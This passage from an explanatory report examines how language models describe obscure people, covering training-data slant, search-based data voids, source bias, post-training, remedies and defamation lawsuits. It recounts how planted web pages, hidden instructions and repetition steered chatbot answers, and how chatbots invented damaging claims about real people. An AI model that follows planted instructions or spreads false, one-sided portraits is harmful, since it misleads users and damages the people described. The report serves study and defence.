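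A rare name loosely resembles the third condition. Most text in Turkmen comes from one country, nearly all text containing the name "Dora Pell" comes from one town, and few outsiders have written anything to balance either source. However, a question in Turkmen affects every word the model reads and writes, while Pell's name is only a few word pieces in an English question. The rest of the answer can draw on everything the model has learned about water commissioners.

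By this reasoning, the studies are most relevant to people with moderate coverage, such as a regional politician whom one newspaper group has described in the same terms for 20 years. They are weak evidence about the tax assessor, at least when the model answers from memory.

### Correlations between training text and stance

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the political slant of entire training collections with models' answers. The study used Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three families of open models whose training text is public. The researchers drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents from each collection. Most documents had no clear political leaning, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one.

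For each of eight policy issues, such as immigration and environmental protection, they calculated the collection's stance as

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing documents).

A set of 600 supporting documents and 200 opposing ones has a stance of +0.5. The researchers estimated the models' stances from 239 statements in European voting guides. Each model responded to each statement 2,160 times, with varied wording and instructions. The average correlation between the documents' stances and the models' was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was already strong in the base version of Olmo 3, so post-training is unlikely to have created it.

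The average covers seven pairings of a model with a collection, five of which involve Olmo 3. Each correlation rests on only eight points, one per issue, so the estimates are very uncertain. Falcon's correlation was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so its data are compatible with no relationship.

A more serious difficulty is that the collections resemble one another. Across the eight issues, the four pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's stances have a correlation of r with its own training text, and that text has a correlation of q with a second collection, the model's correlation with the second collection must be at least

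r × q − √((1 − r²)(1 − q²)).

The minimum is 0.77 when r = 0.92, the figure for Olmo's base model and its main collection, and q = 0.96. The model would therefore match a collection it had never read almost as well as many of its own. This result is consistent with models absorbing the stance of their training text, but also with some other influence, such as how developers choose data, shaping both the text and the models. Ceron and colleagues state that the correlations don't show that altering the data would change a model's stance proportionally.

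A correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a model expresses its stances. If the model expressed every stance half as strongly, its correlation with the training text would be the same.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, a web collection that Google used for several earlier models. The text leaned left on social questions such as abortion and gender equality but was fairly balanced on economic ones. The researchers compared these leanings with models' responses and tested the effect of fine-tuning. They conclude that political bias in web text can carry over into a model's output.

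Both studies concern issues on which thousands of people have written. The method might work better with people, because researchers could compare hundreds of names instead of eight policies. They would rate how favourable the documents about each person in a public collection are, then rate a model's description of that person in the same way. The study could include people who appear in ten documents as well as people who appear in 10,000. It would still show only a correlation, and a scandal would make both the documents and a fair description unfavourable.

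### A direct test

None of the experiments described so far varied the tone of writing about an unknown person while keeping the facts fixed. The studies of invented biographies come close, but they tested which facts a model learned. A direct test would train a model on slanted text about invented people, using the kind of slanted text from the Llama experiment.

Researchers would first write 50 life histories of minor officials, each with a mixture of successes and failures like Pell's. Every document about a person would include all the same facts, so that a favourable account and an unfavourable one differed only in wording. The people would vary in three ways:

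- the number of documents about them (4, 20 or 100)
- the share written by one dominant author (50%, 75% or 100%)
- whether that author's wording was favourable or unfavourable.

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. Each of 50 life histories would be used once in every combination, under a different invented name, making 900 people in all. The remaining documents about a person would be neutral, each by a different author. For someone with 20 documents and a 75% share, the dominant author would write 15 and five others would write one each. The set would contain 300 × (4 + 20 + 100) = 37,200 documents.

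The documents about all 900 people should go into the same training run. If one model were trained only on praise and another only on criticism, each might become more or less favourable to everybody, much as Llama became more favourable to China after training on ordinary Chinese web pages. In a single run, any such shift applies equally to the people praised and the people criticised. The documents should also be scattered through a much larger amount of ordinary text, with more ordinary text after them, so that they don't have extra influence because they came last. A second run would swap the names between favourable and unfavourable accounts to cancel out any effect of the names themselves.

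Afterwards, the researchers would ask the model "Who is [name]?" many times for each person, with web search off. Judges who couldn't see the names would rate the stance of the answers, and separate questions would test which facts the model recalled. For each of the nine combinations of volume and share, D is the average stance towards the 50 people with a favourable dominant author minus the average stance towards the 50 with an unfavourable one.

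The weighted average used earlier to illustrate competing accounts gives some idea of what to expect. If the prior counts as much as ten documents and the dominant author's slant is +0.8 or −0.8, it predicts these values of D:

| Documents | 50% share | 75% share | 100% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.45 |

If individual stances had a standard deviation of 0.4, each D would have a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/50) = 0.08, small enough to detect every value in the table. But if the prior counted as much as 1,000 documents, the largest D would be only 0.15. The researchers would then have to pool the results for all 300 people who had 100 documents each to have a reasonable chance of finding an effect, and they would almost certainly miss it for people with four documents.

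The pattern of results would matter more than any single value.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| D is near zero and the model recalls almost no facts | The model retained too little for slant to affect its answers from memory |
| D is near zero but the model recalls the facts | The model learned the facts without the tone, or post-training removed it |
| D grows with the number of documents | Retention limits the effect, so people with moderate coverage are more exposed than the most obscure |
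| D shrinks as documents increase, at the same share | Thin coverage makes slant more powerful |
| D grows steadily with the author's share | The model averages the accounts, and dominance matters separately from volume |
| D is small at 50% and jumps at 75% | The model adopts the tone of the majority instead of averaging |
| D is clearly above zero where the model recalls no facts | A model can retain an attitude towards someone without knowing anything about them |

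D might also rise between four and 20 documents, then fall between 20 and 100. That would suggest that a model needs some coverage of a person to retain a slant, but that more text after that makes its answer fairer, even if the same author still dominates the coverage. If D is zero but factual recall is good, researchers could also test the base model, since post-training may have removed the slant.

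None of the 900 people has only neutral coverage, so D can't show whether praise and criticism have equal effects. A value of 0.4 could come entirely from the unfavourable accounts. Adding 150 people with neutral coverage, 50 at each volume, would fix this. The design also can't separate the effect of one dominant author from the effect of a lot of slanted text, since the two rise together. That would require another group, in which 15 different authors wrote the 15 slanted documents. If the results were the same, concentration of authorship would matter only because one person's documents tend to lean the same way.

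A null result would not rule out an effect from slanted coverage, because real slant often works by leaving facts out and this test deliberately includes them all. If wording alone had no effect, a second version of the test could remove Pell's savings and her prompt filing from the unfavourable accounts while keeping the language neutral. A model unaffected by "limped" and "scrambled" could still give a damaging answer if no document it read mentioned that she had finished under budget.

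## What happens when the model looks the person up

A model that learned nothing about Dora Pell, the invented water commissioner, can still describe her if a search tool returns web pages about her. As few as four articles can then determine its answer, so being little known does little to protect a person from a slanted source when the model searches.

### From the question to the citations

Suppose 12 web pages discuss Pell. A critic wrote nine of them, and three other people wrote one each. A user asks a chatbot, "Who is Dora Pell?"

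The model starts by writing search queries. "Dora Pell water commissioner" would fit all 12 pages, but "Dora Pell expense reports" would favour the critic's. The user's wording can also steer the search. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published a page on each of a set of obscure topics, then asked chatbots about those topics. The page turned up in 39% of answers when the question repeated some of the page's phrases, and in 31% when the question was neutral.

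A search engine then ranks the results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared ordinary Google results with the Gemini chatbot and with AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google puts above its results. Across 11,500 queries, ordinary search was more likely to return popular websites and those of government and educational institutions. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that the links in AI Overviews overlapped by less than 50% with the top ten ordinary results. If searches about Pell followed this pattern, a generated answer might draw less on the town's own website and more on the critic's.

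Different systems also choose different pages. According to *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), the average similarity between the sources in Grossman's comparison was below 0.2, measured as

sources on both lists / distinct sources on either list.

Two lists of ten that share three sources score 3/17, or about 0.18. Lists about Pell would have to overlap more, because there are only 12 pages to choose from.

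The software opens only some of the pages it finds. If it opened three of the 12 at random, the chance that the critic wrote all three would be

(9 × 8 × 7) / (12 × 11 × 10) ≈ 38%.

With five pages, the chance falls to 16%. But rankings aren't random, and a critic whose website ranks well could easily fill the first five places.

Next, the model condenses the pages into a few sentences. If four pages dwell on the missing expense reports and one mentions the money Pell saved, the model may leave the savings out of its summary.

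Finally, the chatbot lists its sources. In an audit of four generative search engines, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that answers with citations had nine on average. In Pell's case, nine links could all lead to the same critic, even though they look like broad support. A page can also influence an answer without being cited. *Scoring With the Engine* describes research on about 14,000 conversations that found a substantial gap between the pages models apparently visited and those they cited.

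### Data voids

A data void is a search query for which little good material exists. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) illustrates the idea with Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page consisted of pages that websites generate automatically for every town. Hardly anyone searched for it, so the search engines also had little user behaviour to learn from. A new website about the place could have reached the first page fairly easily, and fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page.

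An obscure person's name can also be a data void, and a news event can suddenly lead thousands of people to search for it. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, manipulators tried to link the town, and then the gunman's name, with Antifa, a left-wing movement. Within hours they had influenced the first page of search results. Newsweek ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut it off after "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders".

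Golebiewski and boyd were mainly concerned with manipulation, though they also describe voids that reflect society's prejudices without anyone exploiting them. Pell's critic may be sincere, but the search results would still be just as one-sided. Removing the critic's pages would not solve the problem, because another hostile page could take their place. Golebiewski and boyd argue that someone has to fill the void with good material.

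A single page can also fill such a gap for a chatbot. Guerra and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 56 topics, and their page appeared in 31% of 504 answers. Of the 149 answers that included the page's content, 73.2% did not warn that the source was doubtful. The chatbots added a warning to 41% of these answers when the user sounded sceptical, but to only 16% when the question was neutral, as "Who is Dora Pell?" would be.

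Pages on the least visible websites never appeared in the answers. A model might therefore miss a neighbour's new blog defending Pell but find an article in the established local newspaper. The researchers tested topics in areas such as health, business and politics, but not descriptions of individuals.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much smaller problem in April 2025. The researchers put 13 questions about Russian disinformation to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% referred to the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. Almost all of these references were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered.

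The two results are compatible. Guerra and colleagues counted any appearance of their page, even with a warning, and chose topics with little reliable material to contradict it, whereas news organisations had already debunked some of the Russian claims. Lawfare adds that copying a story across many websites can fill such a void, and that AI summaries then reinforce the story. A question about a town official is more like the narrow questions than the widely reported ones.

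### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that falsely ranked him as the best hot dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost no one was searching for the subject, which made the subject easy to dominate.

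Germain also wrote about traffic police officers he had invented, who were supposedly brilliant at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched for them and got an AI Overview that praised a sergeant in Portland for using hoops to direct traffic and reduce accidents. This is the extreme case of a dominant source, because one author had written everything there was to find about these people. The summary repeated both his claims and his praise.

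A rival journalist, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then published an article in which she ranked herself first, but the chatbot she was trying to influence still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. As in Sutherland Springs, debunking a claim may have made it easier to find.

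The test resembles Kevin Roose's attempt to improve his image, but the influence of Germain's page is much clearer because his claim was false. The test shows that one page can control the answer to a question nobody else has written about, but not how the chatbots would have answered "Who is Thomas Germain?", a question for which a search would find many other pages.

Google has since revised its spam policies to mention attempts to manipulate AI answers, a change it calls a clarification, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. A rule against manipulation might stop a hoax, but it would not apply to an honest reporter who is the only person writing about the tax assessor.

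### When the pages disagree

Search results can contradict one another, just as accounts in the training text can. Schuster and colleagues tested how 13 open models handle this, using 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places, organisations and other things. Each model saw two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and had to choose between the two values.

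The researchers first left out the sources, then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or named person. They measured a model's preference for the source of table A as

P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources),

where P is the probability that the model gives to A's answer. If naming a newspaper as the source of A and a social media user as the source of B raises P from 0.50 to 0.62, the preference for the newspaper is 12 percentage points. The subtraction removes any tendency to choose A's answer for other reasons. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, since models can favour whichever table comes first.

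The models generally preferred government agencies as sources, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations, and most slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the person or thing in question. A model might therefore favour a local paper's account of Pell over a resident's post, regardless of which was right.

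Repetition reversed this order. The researchers compared one table from a government agency with a conflicting one from social media, and strengthened the social media table in three ways.

| Social media evidence | Average shift in preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | All models preferred social media |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points | All models preferred social media |
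| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Models still preferred the government |

Adding a second supporter made little difference unless the table was also repeated. Repeating the table alone worked almost as well as doing both. This is bad for people whose coverage consists of copies. A search for Edwin Marl, the acquitted caretaker, could return several reprints of one arrest report, and the model might give more weight to the repetition than to the fact that they all came from one reporter.

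Telling the models to judge the credibility of sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a reference and minimised

0.2 × (difference from the reference when nothing is repeated) + 0.8 × (difference from the reference's no-repetition answer when a table is repeated).

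The first term preserves the model's original preferences, while the second penalises it for changing its answer because of a repeated table. The model was trained on 1,500 conflicts whose sources were newspapers and named people. It was tested on other invented subjects and on two kinds of source absent from training, governments and social media users. The table shows the results in percentage points for the trained model, which was also told to consider credibility.

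| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Effect of repetition on that preference | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Effect of repetition on that preference | 33.2 | 7.2 |

In the comparison with unattributed tables, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. The method is promising for copied articles, but the test covered only identical tables. Nine hostile opinion columns making the same point in different words would be harder to recognise as repetition.

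The experiment also measured choices between incompatible facts, not tone. Marl's arrest and acquittal are both true, so a model has to explain how they fit together rather than choose between them, which the experiment didn't test.

### The name on the article

A model may associate an outlet's name with quality or bias before it reads the article. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with news about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. For each event, a model had to choose one of three articles.

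The models' choices changed substantially when the researchers revealed the outlets' names. The researchers then swapped the names without changing the articles, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Part of the models' apparent preference for left-leaning and centrist news was therefore a preference for the outlets. An instruction not to favour any source barely reduced the bias and sometimes strengthened it. Smaller models had weaker preferences.

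How often an outlet appeared in the training text did not explain whether the models favoured it. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten public text collections. The models ranked Fox News low despite its high count, and ranked CNN and the BBC high despite their low counts.

A label describing the author can also change how a model evaluates a text it has already been given. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. All four agreed less with the same statements when told that the author was "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest average drop, 6.18 percentage points compared with no stated author.

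These preferences would matter for Pell if a well-known national newspaper had mentioned her once and the local weekly had covered her for years. A model might give the national paper's brief mention more weight than its content deserves. That could reduce the influence of a hostile local source, or let one hostile paragraph in the national paper outweigh a fair local record. The tax assessor's only source is one author, so the model has no other outlet to favour.

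### Searching one side's archive

The closest experiment to a search dominated by one slanted source again concerns governments. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from public collections of training text. They then gave four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, the articles as a searchable source and asked 720 questions about which countries 251 disputed territories belonged to.

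In one version of the test, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian state media, and a question in Ukrainian retrieved only Ukrainian state media. In the other, the search for every question covered media from every country that claimed the territory. The researchers also compared articles in English, aimed largely at foreigners, with articles in each country's own languages. With four models, this gave 16 combinations.

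State media made answers less factual in eight of the 16 combinations and more factual in two, with little change in the rest. Retrieving from Wikipedia made answers more factual in seven of eight combinations. However, answers counted as factual if they agreed with Wikipedia, so Wikipedia had an obvious advantage as a source. Comparing searches of one country's media with searches of every country's media is more informative. Pooling the rival accounts made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but those answers also agreed least with Wikipedia.

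Adding an opposing source can therefore reduce a dominant source's influence without making the answer more accurate. If a loyal friend of Pell's published nine glowing articles to match the critic's nine columns, a chatbot might describe her as "divisive". That would balance the two writers' opinions but could still leave out the ordinary facts of the pipe project. The experiment is only an analogy, because it concerned territorial claims rather than judgements of character, and its models are now old.

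The dataset also shows that, among state media pages in English web crawls, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the final jump to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. Blocking can also affect search. Grossman found that AI Overviews were less likely to use websites that blocked Google's AI crawler, even though Google had access to their content. If Pell's local newspaper blocks crawlers and her critic's website does not, the critic could dominate the answer even if other people wrote most of the coverage.

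### When a search helps

Search helps when a model barely remembers a person. It can replace a guess based on the name with a page about the right person, and it can find events that happened after training ended. Newer pages may also include corrections, and the larger models in Gracia's tests almost always followed a correction that was dated and labelled.

In *ADAM*, Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2025) built a database of about four million people and used it to test models' factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Without access to the database, models scored between 18.9% and 86.5% on simple recall questions about the least popular people, depending on the model and language. With access, they scored between 86.5% and 98.3%. Scores generally rose most for the least popular people, because models already scored higher on questions about the others.

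These scores show the benefit of retrieval under favourable conditions. Cekinmez and colleagues generated the questions from the same database that the models searched, so it contained the answers. Everyone in the database had an English Wikipedia page that somebody had viewed in 2024. The researchers did not measure whether retrieval made the descriptions fairer.

The formula for D, the effect of slant, from the section on competing accounts gives a rough idea of what search changes. The main difference is in k, the number of documents that the prior is worth. For memory, k might be 1,000. For search it should be much lower, since Wang and Song found that a text in front of a model overrides its memory when the two conflict. Suppose that k is 1, that the software opens up to five pages, and that those pages reflect the overall mix of authors. With the same range of slants as before, the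 four invented officials have these values:

| Official | D from memory | D from search |
|---|---|---|
| Coroner | less than 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Tax assessor | 0.01 | 1.28 |
| Harbour master | 0.06 | 1.27 |
| School inspector | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Nobody has measured k for either route, so only the pattern is meaningful. The tax assessor's four articles are too few to affect what the model says from memory. But when the model searches, they affect the answer as much as the harbour master's 40 documents do, because the software opens only a few pages in either case.

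Better search could help Edwin Marl. If the software opened five of his nine documents at random, it would have a 56% chance of finding the notice of his acquittal. If it detected that the eight arrest reports were copies, it would have only two distinct documents to open and would always find the notice. A second query about the outcome of the case could also find it. None of these changes would help the tax assessor, because the same person wrote every page a search could return.

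## How later training and corrections change the portrait

Post-training can change an answer's stance without adding any facts about the person. It can make a hostile portrait more polite or replace it with a refusal. It can also add a bias that the sources didn't have.

### Training a model to take a side

Weeber, Ceron and Padó deliberately added such a tilt in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025). They started with Phi-3.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B, two small models already tuned to follow instructions, and trained them to agree or disagree with 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos. For a left-wing version, they marked agreement with left-wing statements and disagreement with right-wing ones as the better answers, and for a right-wing version they did the reverse.

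Their method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights to minimise

−ln σ(β × [change in log-probability of the better answer − change in log-probability of the other]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant and both changes are relative to the original model. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability at the other's expense. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the better answer is true.

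Both models moved in the intended direction on most of the eight policy issues. Right-wing training had a much stronger effect because the models leaned left to begin with. All the training was in English, but answers in German, French, Spanish and Italian shifted by almost the same amount. The models' short opinionated summaries also shifted, though nearly all versions still leaned left in them.

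The experiment concerned policies and included no training examples about individuals. But a general habit, such as politeness or suspicion of officials, could affect an answer about Dora Pell, the invented water commissioner, even if her name never appeared in post-training.

Developers may also tilt a model by accident. Weeber and colleagues cite earlier research in which instruction-tuned models leaned further left than base models, perhaps because the people who write the training examples tend to be young, well educated and liberal. Rozado's comparison of chat and base models is consistent with this, but in the name-swapping audit, biases were slightly weaker after instruction tuning. It is therefore unclear how commercial post-training usually affects stance.

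### Developers' rules on people and neutrality

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. One of the risks it lists is that a model will share "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person", and its suggested precautions include expressing uncertainty. The rules of an earlier version included protecting people's privacy and assuming an objective point of view, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi.

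Objectivity is one of the list's user-level rules, which users and companies that build on the model can explicitly override. A local newspaper could therefore build a chatbot that describes town officials in the voice of its editorials.

Under the *Model Spec*, instructions inside a fetched web page have no authority. If a critic's website contained a hidden order to call Pell corrupt, the model should ignore it, just as it should ignore the white text on Kevin Roose's site. The rule doesn't protect Pell from the critic's articles, because a one-sided choice of facts isn't an instruction.

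OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they follow it. Anthropic's equivalent document, described in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), plays a crucial role in training Claude.

A model that declines to judge someone may still have a stance that affects other tasks. A chatbot might refuse to say whether Pell is honest and then rank her last of five job applicants. The name-swapping tests found such effects for politicians.

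### Neutral words and one-sided facts

Suppose Pell's critic writes: "The hapless Pell ran a chaotic pipe project that ended a shameful eight months after its deadline. A weary auditor then found that she had not filed two expense reports."

A model that tends to use neutral wording might remove every adjective: "Pell ran a pipe project that ended eight months after its deadline. An auditor then found that she had not filed two expense reports."

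The second version is more polite, and a judge scoring its tone would probably rate it closer to neutral. But it still leaves out that Pell saved money and filed the reports promptly, so a reader would think little better of her.

The study of American political news by Fan, White and colleagues, in which 72.3% of slanted passages worked through information rather than wording, gives a rough idea of how much neutral wording could achieve. If every passage had the same influence, and a favourable and an unfavourable archive produced a difference in stance (D) of 0.7, removing all the loaded wording would reduce D only to

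0.7 × 0.723 ≈ 0.51.

The true figure could be higher or lower, because a single cruel adjective may do more damage than an omitted fact. The calculation also assumes that the model repeats the sources' selection of facts unchanged.

Hedging can make the portrait worse. "Some people have criticised Pell's management" sounds cautious but implies several critics when there was only one. Post-training can't supply the missing facts a balanced answer needs if no document in the training text or the search results mentions the saving.

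### The cost of saying "I don't know"

A model that abstains avoids inventing a portrait, but it also withholds some correct answers, as all four models did in the tests by Kalai and colleagues. This loss should be smallest for obscure people, because a model gives few correct answers about them anyway. If LLaMA-3-8B had abstained on every statement in Cheang and colleagues' study, it would have lost 5 correct answers and avoided 95 errors per 100 statements about the least popular subjects, compared with 52 and 48 for the most popular.

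A benchmark can encourage abstention by deducting points for errors, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5, an error costs one point. LLaMA's average score for answering would be −0.90 for the least popular subjects and +0.04 for the most popular, so it should usually decline to answer about the obscure ones.

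These results concern short factual questions, so they don't show how often a current model would decline to describe Pell's character, or whether it would do so more readily than it declines to give her birthday. Abstention helps mainly when the model answers from memory. If a search finds the tax assessor's four articles, the model has something to report and no obvious reason to say it doesn't know.

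### What each remedy can change

Someone whom a model portrays unfairly might try to change the sources, the model or how it presents its answers. The table shows what each approach could achieve.

| Remedy | Answers from memory | Answers from search | A true but selective portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing independent articles | Only in later models, and probably only with many articles | Possibly within days | Can supply the missing facts |
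| Correcting the original source | Only in later models | Yes, if the search finds the new version | Helps only if the editor adds facts |
| Blocking the name | Yes | Yes | Removes the whole portrait |
| Removing information from the model | Yes | No | Untested |
| Reporting who said what | Partly | Yes | Shows who chose the facts but doesn't add any |

New articles would help the tax assessor most when the model searches. If two other people each published one, the original author's share would fall from 100% to 67%. Under the earlier formula for search, again assuming the software opens up to five pages, D would fall from 1.28 to 0.89. D from memory would stay at about 0.01, because six articles are still a negligible part of pretraining.

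Some evidence suggests that this approach works. Pan and colleagues found that models gave both sides of a disagreement more often when the less-covered side had more documents, and chatbots' answers about Roose improved within days of his campaign. However, Thomas Germain's hot-dog page shows that false praise can work too. The assessor also needs someone independent to write about them, and such a person may be hard to find.

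Correcting a source helps only if the source contains the error. James Keene, the former FBI informant whose memoir became the television series *Black Bird*, complained that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence. Each overview cited a Wikipedia page, but the page contained no such statement, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), so an editor would have had nothing to correct. When a source does contain an error, Gracia's study suggests that models usually follow a dated and labelled correction when given one, but that training collections often keep the old version.

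Blocking is a cruder fix. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that OpenAI told him it could not correct the data. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that it could only block certain prompts. A block on "Dora Pell" would stop a hostile answer, but it would also hide her achievements and affect every other Dora Pell. Fixes may not last, either. Copilot's false claims about the court reporter Martin Bernklau disappeared but returned within days.

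Removing information from a model is harder than deleting a file, because the same weights store many unrelated facts. Developers can train a model to "unlearn" something, but *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which rephrased questions or a little further training recovered the information. Unlearning can also damage the model's knowledge of other subjects.

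Their own tool, Whiteout, overwrites one private detail with a false one. To hide a judge's home address, for example, a developer trains the model on about ten examples that give a plausible but nonexistent address. In tests on seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, this reliably stopped the real birthdays, email addresses and home addresses from appearing, with negligible effects on the models' other abilities. The researchers warn that someone could use the same technique to plant false information.

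Whiteout would not suit the man in noyb's complaint, who objected to a false birthday. It would be even harder to apply to a slant. An address is a single link between a name and a value, whereas an unfavourable view of Pell might involve her name, her project, the auditor and many adjectives. The developer would also have no clear replacement for that view, since a flattering falsehood would be no improvement. If the hostile articles remain online, a search can still retrieve them.

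Developers could instead leave someone's data out of the next model's training text, but they would first have to find it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a person's request for all of their personal data that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI replied that it has no index of its training data by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would miss other mentions of the person. Its search for this person's identifier found nothing. OpenAI also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. For someone like Pell, a filter that caught her name would remove the fair articles along with the hostile ones and leave the model with its prior.

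Asking the model to report who said what keeps the information and shows users where it came from. A user who read "All four articles I found about the assessor are by the same reporter" would see how little evidence supports the answer. This approach depends on the model recognising that the articles share an author, and Schuster and colleagues found that instructions to ignore repetition were usually not enough. The problem is harder with training text, because plausible claims persisted despite explicit warnings in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

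Attribution can also mislead. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that one overview said Keene was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". The judge in his case reasoned that citations make a statement look like a summary of verifiable facts, and that many users would therefore see no need to check it.

### False statements in court

The first major American ruling on defamation by a chatbot favoured the developer. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as involved in embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected Walters's claim against OpenAI on three separate grounds, according to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026). The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken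 the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no damages to recover. Riehl had seen several warnings about errors and concluded that the story was false.

Two American judges let similar claims proceed in 2026. On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. He lists 22 false outputs, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record, and says he first alerted Google in December 2023. To avoid dismissal, he only had to show that he could conceivably win.

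Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot's own output, which allegedly included statements that it had a deliberate political bias and had misinformed 2,843,917 users. A model that invents criminal records could also have invented these statements, but Adams would not rule out the bias theory before the parties had exchanged evidence, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Google attributes most of the allegations to hallucinations by Bard, an older product, and says it addressed those hallucinations in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*.

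Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, ruled on 14 September that Keene's claim could go ahead. Google relied on the Walters decision, but Durkin distinguished a journalist who knowingly uses a chatbot from an ordinary person who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" and expects facts. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements continued into late September 2026, although Google had apologised to him the year before. The day after he filed it, Bot Mutiny found no response from Google on the docket.

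A Munich court went further and held that AI Overviews are Google's own statements, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). It temporarily barred Google from linking two publishers to scams, a connection that none of the pages cited in the Overviews had made. Google has announced an appeal. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the court's reasoning could apply to every AI answer engine if it holds.

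Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case is closer to that of a little-known person. ChatGPT falsely described him as having murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. On 20 March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority under the accuracy rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). noyb's *Complaint* (2025) names OpenAI's American company as the respondent. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. Ireland's regulator has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026.

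ChatGPT has stopped repeating the story, and noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's use of web search. That is encouraging for people about whom a model would otherwise invent claims, but the false association might remain in the weights and reappear when the model doesn't search.

### True statements and missing facts

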